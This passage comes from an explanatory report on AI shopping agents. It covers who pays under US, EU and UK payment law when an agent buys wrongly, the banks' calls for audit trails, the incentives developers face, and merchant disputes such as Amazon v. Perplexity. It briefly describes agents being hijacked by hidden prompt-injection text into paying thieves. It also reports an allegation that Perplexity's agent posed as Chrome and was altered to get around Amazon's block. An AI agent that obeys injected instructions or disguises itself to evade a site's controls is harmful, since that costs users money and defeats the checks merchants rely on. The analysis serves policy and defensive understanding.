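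- A compromised tool: a price-comparison tool copied the card number, and a thief used it to buy a laptop.
- A misunderstanding: the user asked the agent only to find a laptop, and it bought one from an honest shop.
- Regret: the agent bought exactly what the user asked for, and the user no longer wants it.

US law treats these cases differently depending on the payment method. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The main rules in both regulations are much older than AI agents.

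### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition is reproduced on Lexaris, an online collection of legal texts.

A user who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing loses at most $50 to unauthorized transfers. After that, the limit is $500. If the user still hasn't reported the problem 60 days after the bank sent the statement, there is no limit on the loss from later transfers. America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* notes that an institution can always charge the customer less than these maximums. None of these limits applies to an authorized transfer, so the user could lose the whole $900.

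Regulation E makes an exception for people to whom the user has given access. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker. If the user lets such a person make transfers and the person goes beyond what the user allowed, the user is "fully liable" until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. If the same rule applies to agents, a user who orders an agent to stop is still liable for its later payments until they notify the bank.

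The exception doesn't cover a thief who got the card from the user through fraud or robbery. So the user has a strong claim in the compromised-tool case, even if they typed in the card number themselves.

### Whether an agent counts as a person

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, such as a corporation, so software is not a person. But the company that runs the agent is one, and a bank could argue that the user gave the card to that company. No court ruling, regulator's guidance or general card network rule appears to have settled this by early December 2026.

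In the case of the misunderstanding, it may not matter much whether the company counts as the person with access. If it does, its agent went beyond the user's permission and the user is fully liable. If it doesn't, the bank can say that the user made the payment with software, so no other person initiated it. The bank could also say that the user benefited by getting a laptop.

Whether the law treats the company as a person with access or the agent as a mere device matters much more when a thief hijacks the agent. If the company counts as the person with access, the bank can treat the payment as another case of exceeded authority and leave the user with the loss. If the agent is only a device, the user can argue that the thief initiated the payment through it. The fraud rule helps little here, because it covers someone who "obtained the access device from the consumer", and a thief who only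 misleads the agent never obtains the card. A court could reasonably read the text differently.

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, warned in a white paper on payments by agents that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make", as quoted in Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce*. The association also advised banks to expect calls from these customers. In June 2026, Congressman Bill Foster was still asking whether the law was ready for agents' payments that go wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

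### Credit cards

Credit cards give the user more protection against theft. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. If a thief orders something online with only the card number and other details printed on the card, the issuer can't charge the cardholder anything, so the user would owe nothing for purchases made through the compromised tool.

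Regulation Z also has a broader fraud rule. It covers a person who obtained the card "or otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A thief who hijacks an agent with hidden text fits this description fairly well, so the user has a better argument with a credit card than with a debit card.

However, use of a credit card is unauthorized only if the person using it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority is authority that someone seems to have because of what the cardholder did, even if the cardholder never granted it. State law largely determines whether it exists, so the same hijacking of an agent could have different results in different states. In a 1983 Utah case over whether two women's husbands had used credit cards without authority, the court sided with the bank because the husbands had cards in their own names and shops had good reason to accept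 them. A bank could similarly argue that an agent with a stored card and a signed-in session looks authorized to any shop.

Regulation Z treats a family member or co-worker who exceeds the user's permission much as Regulation E does, so the user would probably be liable for the misunderstanding under Regulation Z too.

The table shows how much of the $900 the user would probably lose under these rules.

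| What happened | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Unsettled, with a good argument for $50 or less | Unsettled, possibly $900 |
| Compromised tool | $0 | At most $50 with a prompt report, or $500 with a late one |
| Misunderstanding | Probably $900, unless the shop takes the laptop back | Probably $900, unless the shop takes the laptop back |
| Regret | $900, unless the shop takes the laptop back | $900, unless the shop takes the laptop back |

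When the user doesn't bear the loss, the bank often reclaims the money from the shop. One executive on the industry panel that Kahn covered expected merchants to keep bearing the risk of fraud, as they do for most online card payments. If a thief posed as the shop and has disappeared, a bank or payment processor bears the loss.

An honest shop may also end up paying for a misunderstanding, since it may well give a refund to keep a regular customer. Matt Maher, another panelist, said that if an agent bought him an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would probably complain to the Gap and expect a refund, whatever its terms said.

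### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't consent to. It can make the customer bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, or more if the customer was grossly negligent. It is similarly unclear under these rules whether a customer who consents to using an agent also consents to each payment it makes.

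Shoppers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online orders within 14 days without giving a reason. The US has no general equivalent. The European right was not designed for agents, but it would cover many of their misunderstandings, since a user could return the wrong laptop without proving who made the mistake.

The UK also has a scheme to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving payment companies each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 (Freshfields, 2026). It isn't clear that the scheme applies when the fraudster tricks an agent instead. Freshfields, a law firm, warns that extending this approach to agents could expose payment companies to large total losses, because agents can authorize payments quickly and at scale.

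UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade association, wants regulators and the government to clarify how existing liability rules apply to agents and to consider the responsibility of the technology companies. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability as unresolved. KPMG reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, published a long-term review of AI in consumer finance in July 2026, but a review doesn't decide who pays in a dispute.

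Deciding who bears the loss is harder still when a purchase crosses borders. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that every set of rules under discussion is national, while agents' payments aren't tied to any country. The user, the shop and the agent's developer could each be in a different country.

GLEIF (2026), a foundation that runs a global system for identifying companies, argues that agents raise questions about control but don't fundamentally challenge existing legal principles. That seems right for the compromised tool and for regret, where the old rules give fairly clear answers. The argument is less convincing for a hijacking, where the result depends on whether the law treats the agent as a device or its maker as a person with access.

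### What companies' terms can change

Companies can fill some of these gaps with their own terms. Wells Fargo's terms, for example, treat an agent's transactions as authorized by the customer. But US law limits such clauses. Customers can't sign away their rights under Regulation E, and under Regulation Z an agreement can lower a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use but not raise it. The clause therefore can't make an ordinary theft count as an authorized payment, and it matters most where the law probably already puts the loss on the customer, as in the misunderstanding.

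American Express has taken the opposite approach. "We're standing behind the agents," the company told American Banker in *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider that protected customers against incorrect purchases by AI. With an American Express card, the user might recover the $900 even after a misunderstanding, but users of other cards can't rely on the company's promise.

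Courtney Robinson of Akoya, a company that connects banks with financial apps, told Kahn's panel that companies were negotiating liability separately with each other, without a common standard. Two users affected by the same mistake could therefore get different results because they used different cards or agents.

### The warning from six banks

On September 22, 2026, six banks warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of private data. They were Bank of America and Capital One from the US, NatWest from the UK, ING from the Netherlands, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and ASB from New Zealand.

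According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks found customers enthusiastic about agents but thought the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Customers worried that an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to fraud, and they didn't know who would help them if it did. The banks also warned that agents might ask for card details and type them into websites, or steer customers toward payment methods with weaker protection. This can matter a great deal, since a hijacking that costs a credit card user nothing could cost someone who pays by bank transfer $900.

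The banks planned to ask policymakers for several things:

- Companies should disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction.
- They should be more open about how agents make decisions.
- They should protect customers' data.
- Shoppers and merchants should be free to choose among services that work together.

PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) adds that the banks want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after the payment. Signed mandates could supply part of that record. It would be especially useful to US banks, because in a lawsuit the bank generally has to prove that a disputed payment was authorized. It would also help a customer show that they had asked the agent only to find a laptop, not to buy one. But none of these requests would settle who pays for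 an honest mistake.

The banks also have a commercial interest in how customers reach their accounts. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman warns in *Will AI agents separate banks from their customers?* that agents could push banks into the background of their customer relationships. Bain, another consulting firm, expects pressure on banks' profits if people usually shop with agents through companies such as Google and Apple. A rule requiring services to work together would help banks as well as shoppers by making it harder for one technology company to control access to customers.

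This interest is a good reason to examine the banks' remedies carefully, but a weaker reason to doubt their account of the problem, because the gaps are visible in the regulations themselves. The banks also aren't trying to stop agents from shopping. ING, for example, has demonstrated an assistant that bought concert tickets after the customer chose them and approved the purchase.

Payment companies have mostly responded to these concerns with ways to identify agents. Five days before the banks' warning, Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard had released products to manage the risks from agents and were working with Ant International, a payments company, on a shared way to verify agents. Mastercard says that when an agent made a purchase in Australia, the card issuer, the shop and the shop's bank could all see that an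 agent had paid. That already provides one form of the disclosure the banks want. Visa thinks people will need good experiences with purchases they approve themselves before they hand over full control. Neither approach determines who pays when an approved agent makes a mistake.

### How uncertain liability affects a developer

Uncertain liability can discourage a developer even when the expected losses are small. Suppose an agent makes ten million purchases a year and the developer earns 20 cents on each, or $2 million in total. If one purchase in 100,000 is a wrong payment of $900, the losses come to $90,000 a year, or less than a cent per purchase. The developer would still earn $1.91 million if the law clearly made it cover all of these losses.

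Now suppose the law is unclear, with a 95% chance that the developer owes nothing and a 5% chance that a court decision leads to $60 million in refunds, penalties and legal costs. The expected cost is $3 million, so the developer would lose $1 million on average by offering the feature. These figures are invented, but they show how a developer could prefer a strict rule to an unclear one under which it would probably pay nothing.

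Asking for confirmation reduces this uncertainty. If the user has approved the shop, the laptop and the $900 total, it is much harder to argue later that the agent had no authority to buy the laptop. Suppose requiring confirmation halves the developer's earnings to $1 million but reduces the chance of the $60 million loss from 5% to 0.5%. The expected legal cost falls to $300,000, leaving the developer with an expected profit of $700,000. A developer might therefore require confirmation for legal reasons even if its agent rarely made mistakes.

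Contracts can also make the costs more predictable. Freshfields suggests that financial institutions consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract while the rules remain unclear. A developer that agreed would take on some losses it might otherwise have avoided, but it could cap them and include the cost in its prices. Spending limits also help by capping the size of each claim.

A small start-up may make the opposite choice. If it has only $1 million, it can lose no more than that, and its customers, their banks and the shops would have to absorb the rest of a $60 million loss. Unclear rules may therefore deter companies that could afford to compensate their users more than they deter companies that couldn't.

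## Does the argument for withholding hold?

Unclear liability gives a developer one reason to hold back autonomous purchasing. The full argument for withholding it is broader and has five premises:

1. Developers can't reduce an agent's failures to zero.
2. When an agent can spend money, one failure can cause a large loss that is hard to reverse.
3. Safeguards strong enough to prevent such losses remove most of the benefit.
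4. The developer bears a substantial part of the loss, in money, legal trouble or reputation.
5. Waiting costs the developer less than releasing the feature early.

If all five are true, the developer should wait. But if a cheap safeguard prevents most of the losses, the developer should release the feature with it. If customers and banks bear the losses, the developer may profit from a feature that does more harm than good.

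### Premise 1: failures can't be reduced to zero

This is true, since OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and agents also make mistakes without an attacker. But people accept some failures from other ways of paying. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* reports that in 2023, fraud on debit and prepaid cards from the larger US banks came to $17.63 for every $10,000 spent, or about 0.18%. That rate had more than doubled since 2011, yet Americans made about 100 billion payments with debit and prepaid cards in 2023.

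Agents shop online, where fraud is more common. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that US fraud rates for remote debit card payments were higher than the card fraud rates in Australia (0.19%) and Europe (0.10%).

A more useful question is how often an agent could fail before its failures cost as much as card fraud. The average remote debit payment in 2023 was about $64, so at the overall fraud rate, fraud costs about 11 cents per payment. The table shows the agent failure rates that would cost the same.

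| Loss from one failure | Failure rate that costs as much as card fraud |
|---|---|
| $64, the whole of an average purchase | 1 in 570 purchases |
| $900, the unwanted laptop | 1 in 8,000 purchases |
| $8,000, the whole bank account | 1 in 71,000 purchases |

Without safeguards, Operator made serious errors in 5 of 100 test tasks, so it probably would have missed even the easiest of these targets. Current agents are much better, but no developer appears to have published an error rate for ordinary purchases, which is the figure needed for this comparison.

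The comparison also somewhat favors agents. Their losses would add to existing card fraud, and a new attack could affect many agents on the same day, whereas card fraud took 12 years to double, which gave banks time to adjust. In the earlier example with 10 million tasks a day, hijackings exposed less than a tenth of a cent per task on an ordinary day and $2.40 per task on the day of the new attack, but the average over ten years was only about 0.15 cents per task. Those figures were invented, but they show that an agent can fail occasionally, even in bursts, and still cost less than card fraud. The case for withholding therefore depends on how large the losses are and who bears them.

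### Premise 2: one failure can cause a large, lasting loss

The argument holds for bank accounts. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payments. US debit cardholders bore only 21.8% of losses from debit card fraud in 2023.

A card with a low total limit avoids this problem, so a developer worried about emptied accounts can let agents buy shoes without giving them access to those accounts.

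One reply is that a cap limits the size of each loss but not the number of losses. Prepaid cards are probably the closest existing equivalent, since they typically hold only the money someone has loaded onto them. They had the highest fraud rate in the Federal Reserve's figures, with thieves taking 3.1% of the value spent, almost 18 times the overall rate. The cap is unlikely to be the reason the rate is so high, but the figures show that low balances don't keep criminals away. Even at that rate, someone who spent $200 a month through an agent would lose about $75 a year, which is a bad deal for the user but not a catastrophe.

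So the premise holds for bank transfers and crypto wallets, and fails for small capped cards.

### Premise 3: effective safeguards remove most of the benefit

The main safeguard in current products is confirmation, which takes the user little time. If reading and approving an order takes ten seconds, someone who buys 100 things a year through an agent spends about 17 minutes a year on approvals, as long as it took to buy one pair of shoes by hand in the earlier example. If paying without approval added only as much fraud as cards already have, 11 cents a purchase, the user would lose an average of $11 a year to save those 17 minutes, and many people would rather keep approving their orders.

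EU law generally requires a similar check, strong customer authentication, for electronic payments. The payer must give an extra proof of identity, such as a code or a fingerprint. The EBA found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require the check. The check probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because payments abroad may be riskier for other reasons too. The EBA also warns that fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into approving fraudulent payments, and asking people to confirm an agent's purchases has the same weakness. Still, Europeans put up with the extra step, and it seems to prevent a good deal of fraud.

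Requiring confirmation removes most of the benefit when the user is away, such as during a brief overnight price drop. But the user often knows the product and price in advance then, so a narrow limit can replace the approval, as it does in Amazon's auto-buy. Under either safeguard, users can't tell an agent to buy something suitable and then forget about it. Some people would value that, but it is a small part of what shopping agents can do.

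This is the weakest of the five premises, and its failure changes the conclusion. A developer that can keep most of the benefit with a confirmation step has good reason to withhold only the payments that users don't approve, rather than all purchasing. This is roughly what OpenAI has done.

### Premise 4: the developer bears much of the loss

The Federal Reserve's figures cast doubt on this premise. In 2023, merchants bore 49.9% of debit card fraud losses, card issuers 28.3% and cardholders the rest. If losses from fraud through agents followed the same pattern, the developer would bear none of them.

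Developers can also use contracts to protect themselves from their customers' claims. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to the AI company Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment methods "while disclaiming any responsibility for data security". Kaba was writing as an opponent's lawyer, but the complaint shows how a company can ask for broad access and leave the risk with the user.

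However, a contract with the user doesn't bind a shop or bank that loses money, and it can't prevent bad publicity. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that consumers expect the AI platform to be held responsible when an agent makes a purchasing mistake. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* describes a poll of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the US and UK by Darwinium, a fraud prevention company. When an agent's purchase or account action goes wrong, 39% thought the AI company should be liable, 20% the user, 14% the merchant or platform and 11% the bank or payment processor. Another 15% thought liability should be shared, depending on the situation. These are opinions about who should pay, and 40% of the respondents worked for banks and financial technology companies, which have an interest in someone else being liable.

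The premise is plausible for a large developer, mainly because its reputation is at stake and the law is uncertain. A company with hundreds of millions of users could lose far more from one widely reported theft than it would earn from the feature. But nobody has measured this potential loss, and it is much smaller for a start-up that few people have heard of.

### Premise 5: waiting costs less than releasing early

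So far, the market that a cautious developer gives up looks small. Agents placed only about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday 2026 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). Entering the market late may not matter much either. Forrester points out that, despite Apple Pay's clear advantages in security and speed, it took more than a decade before one in four US online adults had recently bought something with it.

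Waiting also helps if the technology improves in the meantime, as it did when attack success rates fell. But a developer can discover some problems only through real use, such as shops' fraud filters rejecting an agent's legitimate orders.

A more serious objection is that people who want autonomous purchasing may get it from open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which have fewer safeguards. Suppose a million people want the feature, a cautious developer's version would harm one user in 10,000 each year, and an open-source agent would harm one in 500. If the developer releases the feature and all of them use it, 100 people will be harmed each year. If the developer waits and 5% of the million use the open-source agent instead, 100 people will also be harmed. If more than 5% do, waiting causes more harm than releasing the feature.

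These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have counted how many people switch for this reason. Some people will give an open-source agent money to spend, as Pash did with the agent that gave away 52 million tokens. But Pash was a specialist running an experiment rather than a frustrated ChatGPT customer.

The developer that waited wouldn't pay for those losses or be blamed for them, so waiting could cost the developer less and still be worse for the public.

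The argument is good for agents with access to bank accounts, crypto wallets or cards without a low limit. It is much weaker for an agent that has only a card with a low limit, yet OpenAI and Anthropic haven't let their shopping agents pay that way without asking the user first. They may have reasons other than the risk of large losses.

### Low use and poor shopping

Few people may have wanted these agents. The Information reports that OpenAI had hoped 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use ChatGPT Agent. At its peak, about 0.6% of the 680 million weekly users did, and most of them later stopped. OpenAI also halved the revenue it expected from agents in 2025, to $1.4 billion.

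A company with these results has little reason to take on more risk by releasing a more autonomous version. But the figures cover every kind of task, including building financial models, so they don't show how many people would have wanted an agent to buy things. The restrictions may also have made the agent less popular, so low use could be partly a result of withholding.

Agents may also have been poor shoppers. Wahba describes a test in fall 2026 in which Visa told 22 agents to buy a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't ask obvious questions, such as whether the TV had to work for gaming. A 43% failure rate is a good reason for people to check an order before paying, even without the risk of an attack.

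### What shoppers tell surveys

Surveys consistently find that most people don't want to hand over payment, though the questions differ.

| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada | Are you comfortable with an agent completing a purchase and paying autonomously, even if you can set spending limits and rules? | About 75% uncomfortable |
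| Contentsquare, reported by American Banker | 1,300 consumers | Would you let an AI agent complete a purchase on your behalf? | 30% willing |
| Survey reported by Wahba | Adults | Do you trust generative AI to handle transactions for you? | 23% do |

The questions in the table are paraphrases, and only Forrester's clearly describes autonomous purchasing. Someone who would let an agent "complete a purchase" might still expect to approve the total first, so the 30% may include people who only want what ChatGPT Wallet already does. The answers differ considerably when the question is vaguer. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* cites a finding that 70% of consumers are open to using AI agents for shopping.

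Forrester's respondents worried about losing control, errors and liability, the agent's judgment, and the security of their data. Many were happy for an agent to compare products, and some would let it fill a cart. This supports the view that most shoppers don't much mind making the final click themselves and value it quite a lot as a protection.

The reluctance people report in surveys explains why autonomous purchasing would start small, but not why it is almost absent. About 35 million people were paying for ChatGPT when use of ChatGPT Agent peaked. If a quarter of them were open to autonomous purchasing, that would be almost 9 million people, more than twice ChatGPT Agent's highest weekly number of users. Companies often release features for smaller groups than that. People are also reluctant partly because they fear fraud and mistakes, so their reluctance isn't separate from security.

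### Amazon v. Perplexity

Shops can also keep agents out. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began in November 2024, when, according to Kaba, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping in customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked it, and Kaba alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

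Amazon sued in November 2025. A district court granted a temporary injunction against Comet in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court soon paused it, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. The appeals court threw the injunction out on August 4.

The case depended on whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the browser then contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so the court held that the user accesses Amazon, with the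 assistant's help. The court treated a similar California law the same way.

That reasoning may not apply to every agent. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer that contacts the shop directly, so a court could decide differently about it. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to give Comet access, and the court left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). As far as the injunction is concerned, Comet can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users. The lawsuit isn't over, and the Ninth Circuit sent it back to the district court.

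Amazon gave security as one of its reasons, and Kaba's letter cites published reports of prompt injection attacks on Comet. The letter also includes complaints that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and doesn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity, Amazon's opponent in the case, suggested another motive, telling the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising. eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also raised advertising in its own case, arguing that traffic from AI forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before charging advertisers.

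Amazon's policy on shopping agents also suggests that security isn't the whole explanation. The company lets its own assistant buy without asking the customer again, while it blocks dozens of outside agents. There is a security case for this policy, but it also protects an assistant that brought in almost $12 billion in additional annualized sales in 2025.

### eBay's ban and other shops' rules

eBay changed its user agreement on February 20, 2026. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* quotes the new terms, which forbid buy-for-me agents, bots that run on language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". Read literally, the ban on language-model bots could also cover an agent that asks its user before paying.

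The ban doesn't apply to agents that have eBay's permission. eMarketer's *eBay’s agent ban signals the next battle in agentic commerce* infers that this probably includes OpenAI's agents, because the two companies had worked together on Operator. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* says the ban is meant to stop bots from outpacing human buyers or buying goods to resell at a markup. Those concerns would be sensible on an auction site even if nobody could hijack an agent.

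Other shops are more open to agents. PYMNTS reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, a fashion company, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Gemini, Walmart's assistant takes over the basket. Most of these shops seem willing to sell through AI as long as they keep control of the customer.

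Merchants' resistance helps explain why agents place so few orders, but not why OpenAI requires confirmation. Shops that block agents generally do so even when the user has approved the payment, and those that admit agents often can't tell whether the user approved it. If merchants were the only obstacle, agents would buy without asking wherever shops allowed it.

### Did releases follow attack rates or business deals?

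If security was the deciding factor, companies should have released purchasing features as attack rates fell. If it was commerce, they should have released them after deals with merchants and payment companies, and withdrawn them after poor sales. The table compares both expectations with what happened.

| Event | If security was decisive | If commerce was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases Operator, January 2025 | Fits partly. OpenAI reportedly delayed it over prompt injection, then released it with confirmations while attacks still worked in 23% of test scenarios | Fits partly. eBay was a partner, but Operator could use shops without a deal |
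| OpenAI launches Instant Checkout, September 2025 | Fits weakly. The design gave attackers fewer chances, but no published fall in attack rates prompted it | Fits well. OpenAI had deals with Etsy, Shopify and the payment company Stripe |
| OpenAI removes Instant Checkout, March 2026 | Doesn't fit. Neither OpenAI nor the retailers mentioned attacks | Fits well. Few merchants had joined, and sales were poor |
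| OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026 | Fits. OpenAI had reported a large fall in attack rates in September | Fits. American Express, Mastercard and Visa took part |

Commerce explains the timing better than security does. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said it would "soon" add more than a million Shopify merchants, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). By March 2026, only about a dozen were selling through AI tools. Later that month, Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that millions of Shopify merchants could now sell through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini while keeping control of the checkout. The terms for merchants had changed in those weeks without any change in the attacks.

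Google's experience is similar. It worked with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart to develop a common standard for buying through AI, and named Visa, Mastercard and American Express among the standard's supporters. It then announced that the standard would power a checkout in Gemini and in Google Search's AI Mode.

Differences between developers also suggest that security isn't the whole explanation. If it were, Anthropic should have been the first to let agents buy, because its models had lower attack success rates than OpenAI's on the benchmark both companies used. Instead, Anthropic has the strictest published rules on purchases. It may tolerate less risk, or care less about shopping as a business.

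But commercial obstacles don't explain why OpenAI kept the confirmation step, since it had the payment partners it needed when it launched ChatGPT Wallet. Security is an obvious possible reason, along with ordinary mistakes, unsettled liability and shoppers' distrust.

The companies' statements support this division. OpenAI explained Operator's confirmations in terms of harm to users and how hard a mistake would be to undo. It gave business reasons for ending Instant Checkout, and a spokesperson quoted by Futurism said the company wanted to "better meet merchants and users where they are".

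Some of the other explanations come only from outsiders. Forrester noted that OpenAI removed Instant Checkout five days after announcing Amazon's investment, and a week before Amazon made it easier for other merchants to list products in its own shopping service. The timing suggests a connection, but neither company has confirmed one, and weak sales were reason enough to end the feature. The claim that prompt injection delayed Operator comes from a news report, though OpenAI's later publications make it easy to believe.

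Some of these matches could be coincidence, because there are only a handful of releases to compare. OpenAI's next decisions about ChatGPT Wallet should be more informative. If it drops the confirmation for small purchases after attack rates fall again, with no new agreement about who pays for mistakes, security was probably the main obstacle. If attack rates keep falling but OpenAI keeps the confirmation until card companies or insurers agree to cover agents' errors, liability was probably more important.
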